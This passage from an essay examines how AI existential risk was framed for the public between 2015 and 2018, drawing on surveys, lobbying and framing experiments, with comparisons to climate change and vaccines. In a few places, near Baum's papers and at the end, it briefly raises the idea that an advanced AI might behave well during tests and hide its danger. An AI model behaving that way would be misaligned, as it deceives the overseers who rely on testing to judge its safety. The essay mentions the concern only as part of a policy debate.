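
The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that armies, dictators and terrorists would get cheap killing machines, a quite different danger from people losing control of a superintelligence. The signatories also worried that AI weapons would cause a "major public backlash against AI" and deprive society of the technology's benefits. Many of them evidently hoped to preserve public support for AI.

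### California endorses a line about existential risk

In January 2017 the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, where the participants agreed on 23 principles. Most concern research and ethics, but the last five are about the longer term. Under principle 21, people should plan for and mitigate "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Under principle 22, systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled. These two principles were much closer to Bostrom's concerns than either letter had been.

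Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California Assembly, introduced a resolution in April 2018 to endorse the Asilomar AI Principles. LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and an independent as sponsors. One of the Republicans was Jay Obernolte, who would introduce the FRONTIER Act in Congress eight years later. The state Senate approved the resolution 39 to 0. According to CalMatters' *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the resolution took six minutes on the Assembly floor and five on the Senate floor.

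The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) presents the vote as a success, and it did show bipartisan goodwill. But the resolution had no legal force and placed no burden on anyone, so companies had no reason to oppose it. It also seems to have made little impression on the legislature. A nearly identical resolution passed the Assembly by 74 to 0 in August 2023, and no organisation had registered for or against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), says the measure did not specifically address the existential threat scientists had warned of that May, even though the previous page reproduces principle 21, which refers to existential risks. Scott Wiener was already a state senator in 2018, but the idea for SB 1047 dates from the salons of 2023, not from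 the resolution.

### Sceptics, a Luddite award and the Terminator

Many AI researchers disliked the attention. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni published a rebuttal that included a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, and later apologised for it. Some researchers feared for their field's funding, because extravagant promises about AI had twice led to disappointment and budget cuts, known as AI winters. In 2018 Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, warned that large claims would bring publicity, investment and new regulations, followed by another winter.

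Hostility among researchers was less widespread than these examples suggest. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to talk about risk, deliberately including likely critics. Of the 25 who had agreed by the time it reported, fewer than expected were strong sceptics. A few prominent people who were probably sceptics had declined, so the sample understated scepticism. Still, most of those interviewed had not thought much about the question, which suggests that a year of headlines had neither persuaded nor alienated them.

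Opposition outside the field came quickly. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, along with campaigners against killer robots, opponents of genetically modified food and states that banned red light cameras. The alarmists won with 27% of an online vote. Announcing the result, ITIF (2016) blamed Musk and Hawking for "feverish hand-wringing", although its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was a Luddite. Atkinson thought "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten the public and policymakers and reduce support for AI research. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, in ACM Ubiquity, points out that the previous year's award had gone to states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

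The award is some evidence for the backlash claim. Apart from the weapons ban, the people ITIF attacked had mostly asked for research money, and Gizmodo Australia connected the complaint to the mild letter of January 2015. So ridicule did not depend on a bill that threatened anybody's profits. But a press release and an online poll cost very little, and ITIF was not buying advertisements or trying to defeat politicians. Opponents began spending heavily nearly a decade later, when there were bills to stop.

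Newspapers and websites also often illustrated articles on AI risk with the killer robot from the 1984 film *The Terminator*. An expert quoted in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) said that people on every side of the debate found this annoying. The picture was silly, and it could make readers think the article was about a film. It was also misleading, because Bostrom's machine is dangerous when it is very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal, which requires neither hatred nor a robot body.

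### What Americans believed in 2018

A June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults gives some idea of what the public had absorbed (Zhang and Dafoe, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The survey found that 82% agreed that AI or robots needed careful management and only 6% disagreed. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%).

Respondents were surprisingly pessimistic about very advanced AI. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on these results, 34% expected it to be bad for humanity on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", possibly to the point of extinction, while 26% expected it to be good. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that it would exist by 2028, decades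 earlier than AI researchers had predicted in a 2016 survey.

Yet the same people did not treat AI as a pressing danger. Zhang and Dafoe asked them how likely 15 global risks were in the next ten years and how much damage each would do, and they rated AI among the least likely and least harmful. Respondents also rated 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage, and were most concerned about surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy. They gave slightly less importance to failures of critical AI systems that could kill a tenth of humanity, presumably because they thought such failures unlikely. People in a Brookings survey from the previous month worried about jobs, privacy and competition with China.

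The answers may be consistent if people expected the harm to come more than ten years out, as Zhang and Dafoe suggest. Alternatively, many people may have had no settled opinion and simply reacted to each question. Taken literally, their estimates implied that about eight of the 15 global disasters would happen within a decade. Most respondents did not think that Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix's recommendations used AI, so they were judging a technology without recognising it in their own lives. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from around the world, found that awareness of AI was growing but that the public, unlike AI researchers, tended to think of it as human-like.

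Zhang and Dafoe did not ask whether respondents had heard of Bostrom or the open letters, and the 12% who considered extinction possible could have got the idea from films. They did run a small test of celebrity warnings. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and some then read a short news article. An article that quoted Hawking on the threat to civilisation had no detectable effect on the policies people supported. One that quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. Reading one article is very different from being exposed to years of campaigning, but the result suggests that famous names alone would not have been enough. An early campaign for regulation would also have had to contend with the public's lower confidence in government than in industry. In the survey, 26% had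 at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, against 41% for technology companies.

### Baum's warning about organised doubt

In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation, wrote two papers about how the public argument might develop. The first considered whether companies or ideologues could use doubt about superintelligence for political ends. He distinguished sceptics who want to understand the subject from people who express scepticism for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation, and admitted that someone can make the same statement for both reasons.

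Baum's model was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies could make regulation seem premature without proving that smoking was safe, by persuading officials and the public that scientists had not settled the question. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Baum found only hints of this in AI. A few academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had been dismissive, but nobody was paying for a campaign. He expected that to change if AI became very profitable and governments threatened the profits.

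He gave four reasons why organised doubt might work even better for AI than it had for tobacco:

- The experts best able to judge the risk often build the technology. Baum compared this to having agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer.
- Scepticism was already common among computer scientists because of the AI winters, so a company could find sincere sceptics without paying them.
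- Nobody can study superintelligence directly before it exists, whereas climate scientists can at least start from simple physics.
- Some of the companies developing AI also run the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

Baum was right that a threat to profits would bring large, organised opposition, and the fights over SB 1047 and the 2026 elections fit that prediction well. His prediction of the argument opponents would choose was less accurate. The heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, whereas no cigarette company in 1955 would have signed a comparable statement about smoking. Baum had also considered that companies might express concern to look responsible and head off regulation, much as oil companies advertise their solar panels. Investors and trade groups sometimes dismissed the risk as science fiction, but they more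 often talked about small firms, conflicting state laws and China. Someone who fully accepts the argument of Bostrom's book can still be persuaded by those points. A campaign in 2018 that taught the public to distrust corporate doubt about superintelligence would have prepared people for an argument that turned out to be secondary.

### Acting before the misinformation spreads

Baum's second paper argued that preventing misinformation is better than correcting it. He relied on psychological experiments in which people read a story and later learned that part of it was false. For instance, they read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no chemicals. They could repeat the correction accurately but still blamed the chemicals when they explained the fire. False beliefs seem to stay in memory after they are corrected and keep influencing how people reason.

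He proposed five ways to prevent misinformation and four ways to correct it. The first five rows of the table are the preventive measures.

| Measure | How it would work | Did anyone try it? |
|---|---|---|
| Educate prominent people | Brief scholars, journalists and celebrities, as climate scientists have briefed television weather forecasters | Yes, mainly with AI researchers, at Puerto Rico and Asilomar before Baum wrote |
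| Damage the reputations of people who spread falsehoods | Criticise them publicly and urge the press to stop quoting them | A few academics wrote rebuttals |
| Put pressure on companies | Customers and employees demand accurate statements | Little before ChatGPT; in 2024 some AI company employees asked for the right to warn the public |
| Give reporters better debates | Direct them to open questions that have two serious sides | Not on any visible scale |
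| Make deception illegal | Sue or fine companies that mislead the public | Not until SB 53 in 2025 |
| Build expert consensus and publicise it | Find out what experts agree on and tell people | Surveys of researchers, which found wide disagreement; later the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Respect people's motives | Reassure sceptics about what they value, and keep the subject nonpartisan | Partly, as in California's resolution |
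| Warn people in advance | Explain a false claim, and who benefits from it, before people hear it | Not with the general public |
| Refute errors in detail | Explain what is wrong, what is right and why | Yes, in essays that mostly reached people already interested |

Baum admitted that the preventive ideas were more speculative, because psychologists had studied correction far more than prevention. His best evidence was a field experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a random selection of American state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. Those who got the letters were less likely to make false statements afterwards. This works when a fact-checker can establish what is true, but much of the argument about superintelligence was hard to check because it was about the future.

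Baum could point to some plain errors. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence. Baum had found 45 such projects, one of them at Pinker's own university. But on the questions that mattered most, such as whether a dangerous system would reveal itself during testing, he said one side must be wrong and nobody yet knew which. Advocates trying to protect the public from misinformation on those questions would have been asking people to trust one side of an unsettled argument.

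Baum thought legal requirements were the least promising measure because courts are slow. The American government's case against the tobacco companies began decades after their deception did and took ten years from filing to appeal. Yet SB 53 now forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Baum did not foresee that a legislature might include such a ban in a disclosure law before any company had run a tobacco-style campaign.

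His paper also gives a public campaign less support than it first appears to. He ranked the important audiences roughly, with groups that might build superintelligence at the top and the general public at the bottom, and wrote that the public's significance was not yet well established. Quiet workers with good contacts could have done much of what he recommended. He was arguing for speed, whereas the early-framing claim requires publicity as well.

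### What lasted

Public interest faded. News coverage of AI in leading English-language outlets fell after 2018, a year when, according to Timelines Wiki, the AI safety field became steadier and added discussion forums and regular grants. At the end of 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default. The publicity had brought in money and researchers, and the researchers kept working after the coverage fell. Ordinary people had been told about a danger from machines they couldn't try for themselves, and nothing reminded them of it from week to week. ChatGPT later did, so this period supports the arrival claim as far as mass attention goes.

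Some of the ideas did last, though advocates would not have chosen all of them. ITIF's complaint about science fiction in 2016 is very close to what the Chamber of Progress said about SB 1047 in 2024. The signatories of the weapons letter used the phrase "AI arms race" to argue against starting one. By 2018 researchers were telling survey respondents that the race was already under way, and politicians have since used rivalry with China mostly as a reason to go faster. The institute's experience shows how easily opponents can use a frame for the opposite purpose, although the institute didn't invent that rivalry. The idea that AI needs careful management was popular and might have been more useful, but it was too vague to favour any particular law.

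### What a real campaign would have needed

Defenders of the early-framing claim can fairly reply that nobody ran a sustained, well-funded public campaign. Bostrom wrote for educated readers, Musk and Hawking made occasional remarks, and the January letter was for researchers. The one organised appeal to the public was about weapons. Such a campaign might have repeated a single message for years, countered the Terminator pictures, and recruited doctors, clergy, trade unionists and local politicians instead of billionaires.

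Money was probably not the main obstacle to a public campaign about AI risk, since Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI would have paid for several years of serious public work. But the foundation did not want a campaign. It believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate coverage, and that regulating AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good, so a campaign would have needed a donor who disagreed.

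A campaign would also have needed something to ask for. Voters can't act on a call for "more research", and few people in 2016 could have written a sensible law about systems that didn't exist. Campaigners might have asked for modest things that would stay useful, such as a government office to test advanced AI or a duty to report dangerous results. But a clear demand doesn't guarantee success. The weapons campaign had a simple goal, famous supporters and a forum at the United Nations, yet ten years after the letter governments had still not agreed on a treaty.

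Campaigners would have had most difficulty providing evidence that people could see. This became easier in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and easier still in 2020 with GPT-3, which could write a passable news article. Campaigners could have shown these systems to legislators, teachers and local reporters, and explained that the next versions would be much better. They would have had two or three years to do this before ChatGPT, with very little organised opposition.

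## Whether speaking first fixes the frame: global warming, the HPV vaccine and experiments

The early-framing claim holds only if a lead of two or three years over organised opponents would still have mattered once those opponents had money and arguments of their own. Americans have had other disputes about science in which one side reached the public first, and political scientists have run experiments that control the order of messages. None of these matches AI exactly, but they give a fair idea of when a first impression lasts.

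### Global warming after 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a heat wave and a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not natural variation. The testimony was front-page news. Supporters of early publicity about AI have in mind a moment like this, when an eminent expert explains a danger plainly before most people have an opinion about it.

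Politicians in both parties responded. George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised that summer to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it without a roll call. In 1997 Gallup still found almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. About half of each group thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

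In 1989 oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition to resist mandatory limits on emissions. They could build on earlier organised denial, which the literature review *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism* traces to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) describes well-funded campaigns to cast doubt on climate science. So Hansen reached the public only about a year before the main opposition did, and some of his opponents already knew the subject well.

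The parties divided once there was a costly measure to argue about. In the autumn of 1997 the Clinton administration publicised global warming heavily before negotiations in Kyoto on binding emissions limits. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, against about four in ten Republicans. The following year the House of Representatives passed a cap on emissions with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it.

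This record is poor evidence that speaking first fixes a frame for good. It is somewhat better evidence for a weaker claim, that speaking first can fix a frame for a while, because the parties did agree for roughly ten years. Many people who worry about AI expect the decisive period to be short, and they would have been delighted if publicity in 2016 had won goodwill in both parties until 2026. But Congress used its decade of agreement on global warming to approve a treaty with no binding limits. The parties' goodwill lasted while it required little of them, much like the goodwill behind California's 2018 resolution on the Asilomar principles.

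Early warnings worked much better for the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage it. Many consumers stopped buying the sprays before the government acted, and in 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve a treaty limiting the gases. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, but oil companies had no comparable replacement for oil. AI companies are somewhere between the two. They have no substitute for building more capable models, so they would resist a pause about as hard as oil companies resisted Kyoto. Testing and disclosure are much less of a burden, which is probably why several of them could accept SB 53.

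### Why Republicans moved away

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) attributes Republican scepticism about climate change more to Democratic politicians than to industry-funded doubt, the usual explanation. A party cue is a signal of where a party's leaders stand, and people can use the other party's cues to decide what to reject. On this account, many Republicans became sceptical because they kept hearing Democrats warn about the climate.

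Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They then used software to measure possible causes of scepticism in news coverage from the same years. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Their experiment on party cues, with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online labour market, provided better evidence that the cues cause some of the change in scepticism.

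Their earlier study, from 2018, of more than 8,000 news stories helps explain why Democrats mattered so much. Coverage became more partisan as climate change became more salient. Democratic politicians appeared in it more often and consistently supported action, while Republican politicians appeared less and gave ambiguous messages until Barack Obama's presidency. Republicans who followed the news could therefore learn the Democrats' position before their own party had clearly taken one.

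The evidence from polls and news has the usual weakness that many things change at once. Democrats may have spoken up because Republican resistance was already growing, or because a bill was coming that Republicans would have disliked anyway. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which prints the two researchers' argument with a response, includes the objection that people who deny climate change can tell the most compelling story with complete certainty, while scientists have to include caveats and go through peer review. Both accounts could be right, with think tanks giving conservatives reasons for doubt and the prominence of Democrats giving them a motive to accept those reasons.

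Other research also shows that political leaders had a large influence. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. The more political news conservatives took in, the more they doubted climate change, but news made no difference to their views on evolution. Opinion on global warming also varied with leaders' rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment. People presumably get their views on evolution from church and family, so politicians can do little to change them. Hardly anyone grew up with a view on whether advanced AI might escape human control, so in this respect AI risk is more like global warming.

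*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains why opinion on such subjects is especially open to partisan cues. Most people can't judge the science for themselves, so they save effort by following a party or a favourite news outlet, often with little regard for its accuracy. This explanation applies at least as well to arguments about how a superintelligent machine would behave.

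The proposed remedy also affects whether people believe in the problem. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay paired the same forecast of rising temperatures with different policies. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, and 55% did when it relied on the free market. An early AI campaign that asked for a licensing agency might have led some conservatives to doubt the danger itself, while one that asked for protection against Chinese spies might have made them more likely to believe in it.

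If Merkley and Stecula are right, who takes up a warning matters more than when it is given. Hansen could not choose which politicians would talk most about the climate, and they turned out to be Democrats. AI advocates also had limited control over who would talk about AI, but they have been luckier so far. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez could have become for AI what Al Gore became for the climate, but Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn were attacking the AI industry's plans from the right at about the same time.

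Democrats are still arguing about whether to talk less about the climate. Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that in January 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told Democrats to ignore calls to stop talking about it, while others in the party wanted to emphasise affordability. The research on cues partly supports the quieter side, but silence now would not necessarily undo an association that Republicans formed over two decades.

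### Two vaccines

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes cervical cancer. In 2006 American regulators approved Merck's vaccine against it, and a federal committee recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12. Within months state legislators were fighting over whether to require it for girls to attend school. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who has studied this dispute for years, writes in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that political conflict blocked legislative mandates in every state but one.

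Hepatitis B, like HPV, is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, points out that federal health officials recommended a hepatitis B vaccine for all children without controversy, and that the vast majority of states carried out the recommendation. During the years of conflict over the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of children were still getting the hepatitis B vaccine. Objections to the HPV vaccine involved premarital sex, gender roles and the rights of parents. The group's analysis adds that parents could have made the same arguments against either vaccine, so the arguments alone can't explain why only one caused a fight.

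Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame Merck's decisions for the conflict over its HPV vaccine. Normally, federal experts recommended a new childhood vaccine, state health officials added it to the list of vaccines required for school, and parents heard about it from their child's doctor. Merck instead sought fast approval of a vaccine for girls only and lobbied state legislatures to require it. Many parents therefore first heard of it in news reports about politicians and religious groups attacking each other. Kahan and Landrum argue that this predictably led people to judge the evidence in whatever way kept them loyal to their own group.

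Kahan and four colleagues had tested part of this explanation in an experiment with 1,538 American adults, published in 2010. They measured whether people preferred hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility. Some people then read nothing further about the HPV vaccine, while others read balanced arguments for and against requiring it. People with different values disagreed more if they had read the balanced arguments, because they gave more credit to the side that suited them.

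In other versions, the researchers attributed the arguments to invented experts, whose photographs and publications suggested different values. Disagreement grew when the experts took the sides people would expect from their appearance, and shrank when an expert who seemed to share a reader's values took the unexpected side. Kahan reports that news of political conflict also increased polarisation. The experiment shows that signals about who is on which side can divide people, but it can't show how long the division lasts or how much of the real dispute came from Merck's choices.

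Even people trying to defend vaccines can send such signals. In a later experiment, the Cultural Cognition Project showed participants a message modelled on articles that portray opponents of vaccines as enemies of science. The participants began to divide along the same lines as in disputes over climate change, marijuana and teaching about birth control. AI advocates who publicly complain that one party is "anti-science" about AI risk could help create the party division they object to.

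The comparison between the vaccines is limited because it involves only two cases, which also differ in other ways. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, and doctors usually give the vaccine to babies, whose parents are not thinking about sex. The early fight over the HPV vaccine evidently lowered uptake for many years, but it did not make most parents refuse. By 2023, about three quarters of American teenagers had received at least one dose, compared with nearly nine in ten for other vaccines given at the same age.

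The hepatitis B vaccine's quiet success was not permanent either. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed every member of the federal vaccine committee. That December the new members voted to end the recommendation that all babies whose mothers test negative for the virus get a dose at birth. An arrangement that depends on the public deferring to experts can change when a politician replaces the experts, as also happened at the AI testing centre in Washington.

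The larger difficulty for advocates of quiet work on AI is that the hepatitis B vaccine could rely on existing institutions. The federal committee, the state health departments and the family doctors were already in place, and most parents were used to following their advice. Advanced AI had no such institutions before 2023. The institutes in Washington and London were a start, but neither could require a company to do anything. Quiet work before ChatGPT might have done more good if more of it had gone into building a routine government office for testing advanced AI, rather than into research and private advice. In 2016, such an office would have been too dull to attract much opposition.

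Merck also wanted its vaccine to become compulsory, since a mandate would increase sales. AI companies mostly dislike mandates, and would have asked politicians or the courts to stop an agency that tried to impose them. The closest parallel to Merck is Anthropic, which has supported several laws on AI risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused it of using fear to get regulation that served its own interests. Whether or not he was right, a company's support for a safety rule makes it easy for opponents to present the rule as a commercial scheme, as Merck's lobbying did with the vaccine mandate.

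### When a first message survives

These cases differed in many ways besides the order of events, but experimenters can change the order alone. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman did so in 2010 with messages about the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, and about limits on urban sprawl. People read an argument for one side and, some time later, often read one for the other. For example, some first read that limiting sprawl would preserve open space and later that it would make housing more expensive.

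Most people agreed with whichever argument they had read last. Those who first read about open space came to oppose the limits after reading about housing costs. The effect was weaker for the Patriot Act, and people who formed a strong opinion early tended to keep it. But the first argument usually faded from memory and the later one replaced it, which suggests that speaking early often doesn't settle an issue.

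Druckman later suspected that the result came partly from leaving people with nothing to read in between. For *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (2012), Druckman, Fein and Leeper recruited 547 students and other adults around Northwestern University for four weekly sessions on whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. One set of articles said that universal coverage would reduce inequality, and the other said that it would cost too much. In a pretest, people had rated the two arguments about equally effective.

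Participants read two articles on one side in the first session and two on the other side in the last. In the middle sessions, one group read only about subjects such as 3-D films. Another read four more health care articles in each session, all repeating the first argument. A third had 15 minutes to look through 35 articles and could read whatever they liked, or nothing. Four of the 35 repeated the first argument, four presented the opposite one, and the rest covered other aspects of health care or other subjects.

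The table gives average support for universal government coverage, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the first and last sessions. People who read nothing about health care at any point scored 4.90 and then 4.95.

| Reading in the middle sessions | Argument in favour came first | Argument against came first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on health care | 5.43, then 4.47 | 3.75, then 5.35 |
| The first argument repeated | 5.63, then 5.40 | 3.50, then 3.82 |
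| Free choice of articles | 5.56, then 5.19 | 3.74, then 3.95 |

When people read nothing relevant between the first argument and the opposing one, opinion reversed completely, as in Chong and Druckman's work. When the first argument was repeated, or when people could choose what to read, most of its effect remained. Druckman and colleagues had expected this because people tend to look for articles that agree with them, and so read the first argument again. As people read more in favour of a view, they also become more certain of it and more inclined to dismiss the other side.

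The argument against coverage had a more lasting effect than the argument in favour. In the group with free choice, the early warning about cost still left support a point lower than among people who had read nothing on health care. The early appeal to equality raised support by only about a quarter of a point by the end. This is a small difference on one issue, but it suggests that going first may help some messages much more than others.

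These results fit the early publicity about AI risk fairly well. In 2014 and 2015 many people read that Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk was worried about AI. Few of them had much reason to read more, and nobody repeated the warning to them every week. They were like the group that went on to read about films. By the time ChatGPT appeared, most of the effect had probably faded, and the next argument they read would have influenced them more than the early warnings.

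After November 2022, people had a reason to choose articles about AI, and there were several times as many to choose from. In the experiment, an early argument lasted under these conditions. Speaking first may therefore have mattered most in the winter after ChatGPT's release, when people were starting to look for information. To be ready, advocates needed articles, speakers and simple explanations, rather than ten years of publicity. Dan Hendrycks had been preparing roughly these things.

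The experiment has limits that matter for this comparison. It lasted three weeks, while an AI campaign before ChatGPT would have had to last for years. Participants were well informed about politics, and 68% were Democrats. The later side also had only one session to respond, whereas the opponents of SB 1047 had months and plenty of money. Druckman and colleagues note that when people hear both sides at the same time, a stronger argument can beat a weaker one that is repeated. Since Americans in 2018 thought AI an unlikely danger, the warning may not yet have been a strong argument.

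Druckman and Toby Bolsen looked more directly at new technologies in 2011, with experiments on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny carbon structures with possible uses in energy. They gave people arguments for or against a technology, some with scientific facts and some without. The facts made the arguments little more persuasive. Once people had a clear opinion, they also interpreted new facts as supporting it.

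Few people had a firm view on nanotubes at the start, which makes them a better stand-in for AI in 2016 than health care is. If people had formed a clear opinion by then, either that advanced AI was dangerous or that the danger was science fiction, they might have taken ChatGPT as confirmation. The result gives some support to early framing, but only for people who had made up their minds.

### Warning people in advance

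Psychologists call the advance warnings that Seth Baum proposed "inoculation". Bolsen and Druckman tested whether such warnings could protect scientific messages about carbon nanotubes and fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, from politicisation. They used "politicisation" to mean stressing the uncertainty in all science to cast doubt on a conclusion that scientists share.

The survey experiments, published in 2015, had 2,484 participants. Researchers randomly assigned people to read nothing, favourable scientific information, or politicised information. Some people got a warning before the politicised information, and others got a correction after it. Another group got the correction and encouragement to form an accurate opinion. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen 2018) gives the average support for each technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

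| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicised information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Warning, then politicised information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicised information, then correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same, with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

The warning restored nearly all the support that politicisation had removed, while a correction alone only returned support to about the level expected if people had read nothing. These results seem to be strong evidence for acting early, but the effects are so large that they call for some caution. Politicisation lowered support for fracking by almost four points on a seven-point scale, about four times the typical difference between one participant and the average. A few sentences in a survey rarely change opinion that much, and real voters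 hear many other messages.

Warnings did much worse on a subject that was already partisan. Bolsen and Druckman ran a similar experiment on climate change in July 2014 with 924 Democrats and Republicans. A statement of the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change by about half a point among less knowledgeable members of both parties. It had some effect on knowledgeable Democrats but no detectable effect on knowledgeable Republicans.

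When a politicising claim came before the statement, the effect on less knowledgeable people disappeared, and neither a warning nor a correction brought it back. Knowledgeable Democrats ignored the politicising claim anyway. The groups were small, with only about 35 less knowledgeable Republicans for each version of the text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it found nothing like the near-complete protection in the earlier results.

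The obvious explanation is that people had a party position to defend on the climate but not on nanotubes. If so, the time to warn people about misleading arguments over AI was before politicians had taken sides, which favours early publicity. But a more recent experiment suggests that any such warning may have a limited effect. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) tested warnings against dubious claims by experts, having first published their analysis plan. The warnings made people less likely to choose news from unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation itself.

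This method also suits AI risk poorly, because it defends a conclusion that scientists already share. Climate scientists had one, but AI researchers in 2018 disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe, and many of the doubts a campaign would have warned against were sincere and reasonable. A campaign could have warned people about factual errors, such as the claim that nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, but it could not honestly have told them that the main question was settled.

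AI companies could have used the same method. In the experiments on fracking and nanotubes, the warning protected support for a technology against people who stressed its uncertainties. Companies could have told the public that most experts expected great benefits from AI and that alarmists would soon exaggerate the uncertainties. In 2016 the industry had more money for such a campaign than the advocates did, and it might have responded to early publicity with one.

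### A technology people could try

Most people can't observe the global climate, and a vaccinated girl can't tell whether the vaccine kept her from getting cancer, so the public had to rely heavily on what others said about both. ChatGPT's users could see for themselves whether it wrote a decent letter or got a sum wrong. The framing experiments leave out this kind of experience, since participants read articles about nanotubes without using any in between.

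Direct experience limits how far any early campaign could have fixed people's views of AI. Someone who learned in 2016 to fear a superintelligent machine would later have met a polite and useful chatbot, while a person who had been taught to expect prosperity might have lost work to AI or found a data center going up nearby. Early reactions on Twitter already varied by occupation.

It may also have slowed a partisan split like the one over global warming. A Republican whose electricity bill has gone up can form an opinion of data centers without hearing from a politician. This could be one reason, besides the lack of a clear Republican position, why so many voters still agreed with neither party on AI in 2026.

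People learn very little about the risk of catastrophe from using a chatbot, however, because they can't tell whether a well-behaved model is safe. They still depend on scientists, journalists and politicians for that, as they do with climate change, so party cues could still divide them over AI risk even if their everyday experience of AI is much the same.

Early publicity could have helped most at this point, by giving people a way to interpret the product before they tried it. Someone who remembered Nick Bostrom's argument about machines that behave well during tests would have been less reassured by ChatGPT's good behavior. But they would have needed to take the argument seriously and remember it for eight years, and Chong and Druckman's participants often forgot a simpler one much sooner.
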